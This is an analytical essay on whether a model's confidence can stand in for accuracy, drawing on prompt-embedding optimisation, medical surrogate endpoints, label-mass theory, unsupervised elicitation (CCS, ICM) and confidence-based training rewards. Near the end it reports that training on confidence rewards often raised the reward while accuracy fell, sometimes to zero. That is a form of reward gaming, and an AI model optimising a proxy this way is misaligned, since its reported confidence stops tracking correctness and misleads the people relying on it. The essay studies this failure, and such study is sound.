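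Order Check is also somewhat more informative than the researchers suggest. A task that starts at perfect accuracy cannot improve, so it always ranks near the bottom by accuracy gain. It strengthens the correlation if its proxy gain is also small and weakens it if its proxy gain is large. Since the researchers attribute part of Qwen's weak result to Order Check, Qwen's confidence presumably rose by more than average on that task.

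Excluding Duplication Check is much harder to defend. Qwen started at 0.73, so it had plenty of room to improve. The task was excluded because its proxy gain did not transfer, but the test is meant to find out whether proxy gains transfer, and removing the cases where they don't will make almost any proxy look good. If two-answer tasks are unsuitable, that is a finding about where the proxy fails. A rule set in advance to exclude them would also have removed Duplication Check for Llama, whose accuracy on it rose by 0.07.

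Saglam and Kalogerias report the failure for Qwen and include all the tasks in the combined test. The 10-task result is best treated as a hypothesis to check on new tasks.

### How much can 12 tasks show?

With 12 tasks and a one-sided 5% threshold, a test has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. This chance, called statistical power, is about 25% for a true correlation of 0.3 and 80% for one of 0.7. Reaching 80% power for a correlation of 0.5 would take about 25 tasks.

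All three results are weak evidence, Qwen's against the proxy and the other two for it. With 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a rho of 0.55 runs from just below zero to about 0.86, and the interval for a rho of 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to 0.65. These intervals overlap so much that the three models could all have the same underlying correlation.

Ties in accuracy gain reduce the information further. The gain was zero on three tasks for Qwen, four for Llama and five for Gemma. Rho does not depend on which task in a tied group had which proxy gain, so swapping the largest and smallest proxy gains among Gemma's five tied tasks would not change it.

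One of Gemma's five is Format Check, where the method skipped every question. The proxy gain and the accuracy gain were therefore both zero, yet the task still counts as a point where small gains go together. It adds about 0.14 to Gemma's rho, which could easily fall below 0.536, the cut-off for 11 tasks, without it. Skipped questions may have a similar but smaller effect elsewhere, because each one adds a zero to both of a task's averages.

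The accuracy gains are also noisy, since each task has only 100 to 300 questions. With Qwen, Format Cloning gained four correct answers out of 100 and Format Conversion gained five out of 120. Format Conversion ranks higher by less than 0.2 percentage points, and one different answer could reverse the order. Such noise usually weakens a measured correlation, so the true correlation between confidence gains and accuracy gains may be stronger.

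### Across tasks and within a task

Even a strong correlation across tasks would not show that further optimisation helps on any one of them. The next table gives an invented example in which the optimiser runs on two tasks for 50 steps.

| | Proxy gain at step 10 | Accuracy gain at step 10 | Proxy gain at step 50 | Accuracy gain at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
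| Task B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

At step 50, Task B has both the larger proxy gain and the larger accuracy gain, so the correlation across tasks is positive. But on both tasks, the last 40 steps raised the proxy and lowered accuracy. Someone who measured only the start and the end would conclude that the proxy worked well and might run the optimiser longer.

Saglam and Kalogerias compare accuracy only before and after optimisation, so their results cannot rule out that it rose and then fell back in between. They suggest that stopping earlier would solve the problem on Duplication Check. That would help if accuracy did rise and fall back, but if it never rose by more than 0.02, stopping earlier would only reduce computation.

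The relationship between confidence and accuracy across groups of questions can differ sharply from the relationship within a group. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%. Its confidence, measured by how well repeated answers agreed, fell from 51.3% to 35.9% because the model spread its responses over several correct answers. Across the four groups, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Among questions with a single correct answer, the same kind of measure still helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

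A correlation across tasks could also come from a third factor, such as room for improvement. A model that starts a task with low confidence and low accuracy can gain a lot on both, while one that starts high can gain little on either. The two gains would then rise together even if the change in confidence had no effect on the answers. Comparing tasks with similar starting points would help separate these explanations, but 12 tasks are too few to group this way.

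### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* such as blood pressure instead. They then need to know whether a treatment that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome that matters to patients.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. An individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. A trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome. A good surrogate needs both, because a marker can track how well patients do even though changing it with a treatment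 does nothing for them (*Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*).

Manyara and colleagues illustrate the difference with two trials. One used parathyroid hormone level as its surrogate because patients with very high levels had higher rates of death, heart disease and fractures. This is only an individual-level association. The other used blood pressure, which had much better support. In an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in cardiovascular disease and death.

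Evidence that confident answers are more often right is like the evidence about parathyroid hormone. The test by Saglam and Kalogerias is closer to the evidence about blood pressure, because it compares changes in confidence with changes in accuracy, using tasks in place of trials. This is a strength of their paper, since much of the research on model confidence tests only whether confidence predicts accuracy. They tested one method on one benchmark, so the nearest medical equivalent is probably a single large trial split by hospital. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, include such trials among the acceptable sources of trial-level evidence.

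Medical agencies look for much stronger correlations. According to Taylor and colleagues, there is no agreed international minimum, but the German agency IQWiG and European guidance describe a correlation of at least 0.85 as high. Their example is the rate at which kidney function declines, which researchers validated as a surrogate for kidney failure using data from 66 trials. The treatment effect on the surrogate explained 97% of the variation in the treatment effect on the clinical outcome, with an interval from 82% to 100%. On average, slowing the yearly decline by 0.75 units was associated with a 23% lower hazard of the clinical outcome.

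A rho of 0.5 to 0.6 is far below this standard, although many surrogates in use also fall short of it. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which, for 52% of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate had a correlation of 0.7 or less with treatment effects on overall survival. Only 23% reached 0.85.

A surrogate may also work for one treatment but not another. Taylor and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular death with statins but seems less predictive with other cholesterol drugs, such as fibrates. Similarly, a correlation found by adjusting prompt embeddings would not show that the same proxy is safe to use as a training reward, because training changes the model itself.

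### What would a stronger test report?

A better test could start with the data Saglam and Kalogerias already have. If they published the proxy gain for each task and model, others could calculate every rho and see how much each task contributes. Repeating the test 12 times, leaving out a different task each time, would show whether the result depends on one or two points. A rho that stayed significant in all 12 repeats would be far more convincing than one that became significant after two chosen exclusions.

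The p-values should come from a permutation test. The test keeps the proxy gains fixed, shuffles the accuracy gains among the tasks, and counts how often the shuffled data give a rho at least as high as the real one. Twelve tasks have about 479 million possible orders, but a random sample of them gives a good estimate. The test handles ties correctly because the tied values stay in the data.

Standard software often uses an approximation instead. According to the documentation for SciPy's *spearmanr*, its p-value is accurate only for samples of more than 500. In one of the documentation's examples, with six observations, the approximate p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. In SciPy's longer guide, an example with seven observations and some ties gives a one-sided p-value of 0.040 by approximation and 0.046 exactly. The error shrinks as the sample grows, and for 12 tasks without ties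 the approximate cut-off is 0.497 and the exact one is 0.503. But Llama's and Gemma's p-values may be close enough to the threshold for a small error to matter.

A permutation test could also replace Fisher's method, and it would not assume that the three models are independent. Applying the same shuffle to all three would preserve any similarity between them. The test would then compare their average rho with the averages from the shuffled data.

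Rho uses only the order of the gains, so it would be the same if every accuracy gain were ten times smaller. It would also help to report how much accuracy rises for a given rise in the proxy, with a confidence interval. Medical researchers often calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant benefit to patients. The equivalent here would be the smallest proxy gain that predicts higher accuracy on a new task. Researchers could test such predictions by fitting the relationship on 11 tasks and checking how well it predicts the accuracy gain on the twelfth.

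The most valuable addition would be to record both the proxy and the accuracy throughout the search. This would show whether accuracy keeps rising with the proxy, levels off or starts to fall. For Qwen, measuring accuracy at every step would mean generating about 122,000 answers, from roughly 60 steps for each of 2,040 questions. Measuring it at every tenth step would need only about 12,000. The optimiser would still not use the correct answers, which would be needed only to measure accuracy.

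## Why can confidence rise without accuracy when only two answers are possible?

On Duplication Check, Qwen's confidence rose a lot but its accuracy barely rose, which Saglam and Kalogerias attribute to the small number of labels. A model can become more certain that the next word will be True or False without getting better at telling which is right. But Llama improved on this task with the same two labels, and confidence can rise without accuracy in other ways too. The published results do not show which of these happened with Qwen, though the optimiser seems more likely to have fitted the particular demonstrations than the output format.

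### Splitting confidence into two parts

The *label space* of a task is the set of answers it allows, in this case True and False. *Label mass*, M, is the total probability that the model puts on all of them together. The log-probability of an allowed answer is the sum of two parts:

ln P(True) = ln M + ln(P(True) / M)

The model's confidence depends on how much probability it gives to True and False together, and on how that probability is split between them. Only the split affects which of the two it chooses.

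Suppose optimisation moves probability from other tokens to the two labels.

| | True | False | Other tokens | Label mass | True's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

True's log-probability rises from −1.20 to −0.56. The whole increase comes from label mass, whose logarithm rises from −0.69 to −0.05, while the logarithm of True's share stays at −0.51. The probability of False nearly doubles as well. The model now assigns more probability to whichever label is correct, but the ratio of True to False is still three to two.

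The proxy used by Saglam and Kalogerias rises in this case just as it would if the model were learning. When each label is a single token, all three parts of the proxy grow in proportion to the label probabilities. If a prompt has four demonstrations labelled True followed by four labelled False, and the model assigns the probabilities in the table every time, the proxy rises from 0.21 to 0.40 even though the model makes the same prediction for every input.

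Adding probability to the labels can still improve accuracy in two ways. First, the added probability may not divide evenly between them. If "No" had a probability of 0.25 before optimisation and all of it moved to False, False would reach 0.45 and overtake True. Second, the model may have been giving answers outside the label space. Saglam and Kalogerias take the most likely token at each step and count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly. If "The" started with a probability of 0.40, the model would begin its answer with "The" and be marked wrong. Moving that probability to the labels would produce a valid answer, which might be right, but the gain would come from formatting.

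An option can be the most likely token even when the options together have a low probability. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) compared two checks on whether a model is answering in the required form. One tests whether the options together have more than half the probability, and the other tests whether the most likely token is an option. Over 1,024 readings from 16 combinations of model and prompt, the checks gave different results only 13 times. In 11 of those, an option was the most likely token although the options together had less than half the probability.

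The scoring rule can also change which answer is selected. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option that a model can write as two different tokens, each with a probability of 0.25. Their sum, 0.50, is higher than the 0.40 for another option, but a model that always outputs its most likely token would choose the other option.

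Some recent evaluations report both parts of confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) records the raw probability of the predicted letter and that letter's share of the total probability on the answer letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three scores: the probability of the right answer, its share among the options, and accuracy. If True is the right answer in the example above, the first score rises from 0.30 to 0.57 while the other two stay the same.

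Qian and colleagues looked for scores that track progress during a model's initial training by rising steadily, being clearly distinguishable from chance and ranking models consistently. By these criteria, the raw probability of the right answer worked best for small models, while accuracy compared better for larger ones than it had for small ones. Accuracy is a coarse measure early in training because it doesn't change until the right answer becomes the most probable. But a score that tracks progress well during initial training can still be a poor target for an optimiser that can raise label mass alone.

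### Wider gaps and memorised labels

Confidence can also rise without accuracy when label mass is already close to 1. Suppose the model gives the right label in one demonstration a probability of 0.60. Raising this to 0.99 adds 0.39 to that demonstration's confidence, but the prediction was already correct. In another demonstration, raising the right label from 0.49 to 0.51 corrects a wrong prediction but adds only 0.02. The first change therefore raises the proxy far more, although only the second improves accuracy.

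On a new question, a wider gap between the two labels helps only if it favours the right one. An optimiser could strengthen the model's existing preferences, whether right or wrong. It could also make the model favour one label across questions, which would correct some answers and make others wrong.

A model can favour one label almost regardless of the input. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested five models on the same film-review demonstrations, changing only the two label words. With *safe* and *unsafe*, iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 gave the positive label at most 3% of the time, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, while Llama-3 recovered steadily as the number of demonstrations grew. With *strong* and *weak*, all five models worked normally. On a test with equal numbers of each label, a model that always gives the same label scores 50%, no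 matter how confident it is.

A proxy based on given answers discourages this kind of collapse as long as the demonstrations include both labels. With four of each, a model that always predicts True with a probability of 1 has a mean confidence of only 0.5 in the given answers. To score much higher, it has to distinguish the demonstrations labelled True from those labelled False.

It could do this by learning the rule or by fitting the eight labels individually. Eight two-way labels have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so they carry at most eight bits of information. By comparison, an average Duplication Check prompt has 475 tokens, or about 1.2 million numbers in Qwen's embeddings, and the optimiser can adjust most of them.

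A single embedding can hold far more than eight bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits. In its experiments, Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed 7,168 tokens of text from 16 trained vectors. The search by Saglam and Kalogerias is much cruder, but on this task it still tries about 560 random directions to fit eight labels.

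The fitting could be very local. A shift in the embeddings just before the third label might act as a hidden cue that makes the model predict True there. Because each position has its own adjustment, the same words in the final question would not carry that cue. The model's confidence in the demonstrated label would rise, but it would be no better at the task.

### Does more label mass bring more accuracy?

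Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured label mass directly in six models from the GPT-3 period. They used multiple-choice questions with four or five options and prompts with zero to eight examples. The prompts presented the question alone, with the options in a sentence, or with the options in a lettered list. With a lettered list and one example, label mass was close to 100% in every model.

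Accuracy did not rise in the same way. For each model and dataset, the table shows Spearman's rho between label mass and accuracy across the prompts.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| OPT 30B | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.42 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
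| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Curie and OPT did best when the prompt contained only the question, which was also the prompt that gave them the lowest label mass. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this prompt is closest to the plain text prediction they were trained on. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, did well only when the prompt included the options. FLAN-T5's training data included CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, which makes its perfect correlations on those two datasets less surprising.

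These correlations do not isolate the effect of label mass, because the prompts differ in other ways. A model that sees a lettered list has to match its answer to a letter, which is a different task from completing a sentence. Another comparison in the study comes closer to separating the two parts of confidence. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, showing the options without the question raised average label mass from 0% to 67% but accuracy by only about six percentage points. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and label mass by three. The models therefore got the answer format mainly from the options, while the question helped them choose an answer.

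Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when missing label mass can affect the choice. Some of it may belong to other wordings of an allowed answer, such as "bathtub" for "whirlpool bath". Even if all of it belonged to the second-placed option, the order could not change when

1 − M < P(first option) − P(second option)

In the example with True and False, optimisation reduces the missing probability from 0.50 to 0.05 and widens the gap between the labels from 0.10 to 0.19. Before optimisation, the missing probability was larger than the gap, so counting other wordings could have changed which answer was more probable. Now that it is smaller than the gap, any further improvement in accuracy has to come from the model distinguishing better between the two labels.

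The same issue arises when researchers try to predict benchmark scores from a model's size. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Accuracy depends on these probabilities, so it can't be predicted from the probability of the right answer alone.

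Demonstrations may teach a model which answers are possible more than they teach the rule for choosing between them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones from the same set of possible labels. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, performance generally dropped by no more than five percentage points. Using random English words as labels instead lowered it by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label from the input. The demonstrations evidently helped by showing the possible answers, even when those answers were paired with inputs at random.

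That result does not carry over directly to Duplication Check. The datasets covered familiar tasks such as sentiment analysis, where a model can often work out what to do without correctly labelled examples. ICLEval tests whether a model can infer a rule from the examples, so their labels should matter more.

Later work has looked for separate processes inside the models. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, found evidence that a model first works out an answer and then maps it to the label words, in different layers. The first step stays the same if the labels change from "true" and "false" to "cat" and "dog". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) scores individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, on their ability to favour the set of possible labels (label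 mass) and their ability to favour the right label over the wrong ones (discrimination). An optimiser could plausibly strengthen the first ability without strengthening the second.

### Does this explain Duplication Check?

Saglam and Kalogerias think Qwen already understood the task well, so further optimisation only fitted the output format. But its starting accuracy was only 0.73, which a model would reach by answering about 46% of the questions reliably and guessing the rest with even odds. Qwen may have been able to follow the True-or-False format without being able to tell which answer was correct.

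Having few possible answers is also not enough to cause failure. On the same 300 questions, Llama gained more than 20 correct answers, Gemma gained 11 and Qwen gained 7. Llama is a much better counterexample than Gemma, whose result is weak evidence because a model that guessed every time could easily match its final score of 0.53.

The contrast between the models may be partly noise. If 30 of a model's 300 answers changed at random, a net change of five or six in either direction would be normal. So Qwen's gain of seven answers is consistent with no improvement, or with one about as large as Gemma's.

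A comparison in the same paper makes it less likely that Llama's gain came from better formatting. Contextual Calibration and DC-PMI always choose one of the allowed labels, so invalid answers cannot lower their scores. On Llama they scored 0.60 and 0.67, below the 0.69 of the unmodified prompt. If invalid answers had been a major problem, these methods should have helped. But they also change the balance between the labels, which may have hidden any benefit from avoiding invalid answers.

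The demonstrations are another reason to doubt the formatting explanation for Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that one demonstration could bring label mass close to its maximum in much older models, and Qwen had eight. They tested only questions that each had their own options, but note that demonstrations may have an even larger effect when every question shares the same labels. If Qwen's label mass was already near 1 after two or three demonstrations, there was little left to gain from formatting.

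The first demonstration is an exception, since nothing before it shows what the labels are. If the model has no reason to prefer either label, formatting alone can raise the probability of the first label from 0 to at most 0.5. This adds no more than about 0.08 to the proxy if the other seven labels already have probabilities of at least 0.5. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two labels on all eight demonstrations has a proxy value of at most 0.45, even with a label mass of 1. A value well above that requires the model to favour the demonstrated labels over the alternatives.

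Saglam and Kalogerias describe Qwen's proxy gain as large, so wider gaps or memorised labels are more likely explanations than label mass. This is an inference, because they do not report label mass separately. They could calculate both parts of confidence at every step with little extra computation, because the forward pass that gives the probability of the demonstrated label also gives the probability of the other one. The next table shows what each explanation predicts.

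| Explanation | Label mass | Right label's share in the demonstrations | Right label's share on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better formatting | Rises | No change | No change |
| Wider gaps | No change | Rises where it was above 0.5 | Rises on questions the model gets right, falls on the others |
| Memorised labels | No change | Rises | Little change |
| Better grasp of the rule | No change | Rises | Rises |

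Counting invalid answers would also help. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) sorts a model's outputs into those in the wrong format, those in the right format but without an allowed label, and those with an allowed label. Comparing these counts before and after optimisation would show how many of Llama's additional correct answers had previously been something other than True or False.

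The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the optimiser memorises labels from the start, stopping it earlier will not raise accuracy. A better safeguard would be to leave one demonstration out of the proxy and stop when confidence in that demonstration's label no longer rises.

### Confidence in yes-or-no answers without any labels

A measure of a model's confidence in its own answers is not tied to any correct answers, whereas demonstrated labels tie the proxy to at least some. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to make up for this by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They looked for something inside the model that follows this rule.

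Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's internal activations for both versions. It then trains a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. These probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, come from the probe and not from the model's output. The probe's training minimises the average of this loss:

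L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one probability is 0. The table shows why the method needs both terms.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
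| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could score perfectly by answering 0.5 to everything. Without the consistency loss, it could call every statement false.

The last two rows show that a confident "Yes" and a confident "No" have the same loss, so a probe that confidently answered "Yes" to every question would have the lowest possible loss. CCS prevents this by first subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and doing the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives both groups the same average score, so it cannot rate every "Yes" version as true and every "No" version as false.

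CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Ordinary prompting reached 67.2% after an adjustment to balance the two answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS divides the questions into two groups without identifying which one means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The datasets also had equal numbers of each label, which suits a method that has to split questions in two.

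Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the minimum loss of zero without detecting the truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is always zero. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h must be 0.

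The proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a meaningless feature to film reviews. They put "Banana" at the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" at the end of the rest, then trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

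Real data rarely contains such an obvious distraction, but a more natural one had a similar effect. When the prompt included a character called Alice and her opinion of the film, the probes learned to predict that opinion. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the CCS loss, made similar predictions to CCS. The result therefore seems to depend mostly on which feature stands out in the activations, and CCS works when that feature is the truth.

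### How can a method avoid giving every item the same label?

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that support one another. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), asks how well a model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. The score for a set of labels is

U = α Σ ln P(label | its input and all other labelled examples) − I

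where I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term closely resembles the mean confidence that Saglam and Kalogerias optimise. They keep the labels fixed and adjust the prompt's embeddings, whereas ICM keeps the model fixed and changes the labels.

Labelling every statement True can score well on the predictability term, because after a long run of True labels a model will confidently predict another. The contradiction count should prevent this, but it can be too weak. Consider four statements that form two contradictory pairs. Suppose the model predicts each label with a probability of 0.95 if all four are True, and 0.90 if the labels are correct. With α = 50, the starting value Wen and colleagues use, the predictability term is −10.3 for the identical labels and −21.1 for the correct ones. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so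 the identical labels lose another 4 points, but their total of −14.3 is still higher than the correct labels' −21.1.

ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly. It starts with a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. When a new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts the change if the overall score improves, and occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

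The consistency rule matters more on some tasks than on others. The Alpaca dataset asks which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, and each comparison can appear in both directions. The rule requires opposite labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, removing the rule rarely led to identical labels and did only moderate harm. The rule there only forbids labelling two different answers True, so the search can still label everything False. The predictability term must therefore do more to prevent identical labels on that task.

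The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark. It also gives the accuracy of CCS for the best layer and the better of the two ways to assign true and false.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
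| Comparing responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Predicting an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The Alpaca figure in the second column comes from crowdsourced labels, which ICM beat. On the gender task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a larger-scale version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

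These results show that optimising a model's agreement with itself can produce large gains even when there are only two answers. The gains depend on the model already having the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no way to know about the preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that this kind of optimisation succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

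In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods under harder conditions. The methods included CCS and a relative of ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, they added extra punctuation to either the right or the wrong solution to each mathematics problem. In another, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did well reliably, and combining several predictors only partly helped.

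They also varied the balance of the labels. In one dataset, where the task was to spot malicious computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. Safeguards against identical labels can do harm when the labels are this unbalanced. If every example is safe, they should all get the same label, but CCS cannot do that with a linear probe, so it has to divide the examples by some other feature.

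## What happens when confidence becomes the training reward?

Unlike prompt tuning, training on a confidence reward changes the model's weights, which affects its answers to every later question. In the first experiments, such training raised accuracy without an answer key, sometimes almost as much as training with one. In longer runs, the reward usually kept rising while accuracy fell, in some cases to zero.

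### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, the training software samples several responses to a question, gives each one a number called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so someone has to supply the correct answers. Reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) instead computes the reward from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

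Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question. Two are correct, four share a wrong answer, and two give other wrong answers. If the reward is based on an answer key, the correct responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the rest have −0.58. If the reward goes to the most common answer instead, the four responses that share a wrong answer have an advantage of 1 and the other four, including the two correct ones, have −1, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

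Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

### Five rewards that need no answer key

In the formulas below, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, yₜ is the token the model wrote there, T is the response's length in tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The last two columns apply each formula to the earlier example, in which a model answers with one token, either Canberra (0.6), Sydney (0.3) or Melbourne (0.1).

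| Reward | Formula | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/T) Σₜ (1/V) Σᵥ ln(V pₜ(v)) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v) | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the sample, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

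Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's distribution. Like entropy, it depends on the whole distribution and not on which token the model wrote. The answers Canberra and Sydney therefore earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favour either. In longer responses, both rewards favour wording that makes the model more confident in the tokens that follow.

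Entropy and self-certainty also respond to different changes. If Melbourne's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01, Canberra's rises to 0.69, and Sydney, the main competing answer, stays at 0.30, entropy falls by about a quarter, from 0.90 to 0.66. Self-certainty rises fourfold, from 0.24 to 0.96, because it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and so depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

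When a model samples each token from its predicted distribution, the expected log-probability at that position is the negative entropy of the distribution, which is why He and colleagues call the average log-probability reward "trajectory-level entropy". Multiplying this average by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the probability of the whole response.

Majority vote compares only final answers, so two different derivations of the same answer count as agreement. With enough samples, the vote almost always rewards the answer the model was already most likely to give.

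He et al. write these rewards as versions of one formula and argue that, for all of them except self-certainty, more probable responses earn higher rewards. This is not strictly true of token entropy, as the equal values for Canberra and Sydney show. Still, all five rewards are highest when the model's outputs are concentrated.

### The first results

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term RLIF and a method called Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with seven responses per problem. The table gives the 3B model's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O).

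| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| Correct answers | 0.826 | 0.636 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| Most common answer | 0.820 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
| Self-certainty | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain that rewarding correct answers did, and rewarding the most common answer produced nearly all of it. On programming, which was not part of the training, self-certainty did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty transfers better because it rewards the whole response and not just the final answer. Rewarding self-certainty also made the 3B model's responses much longer.

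The 1.5B model improved far more, from 0.002 to 0.711 on GSM8K, but it initially produced repetitive text. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer in the expected format.

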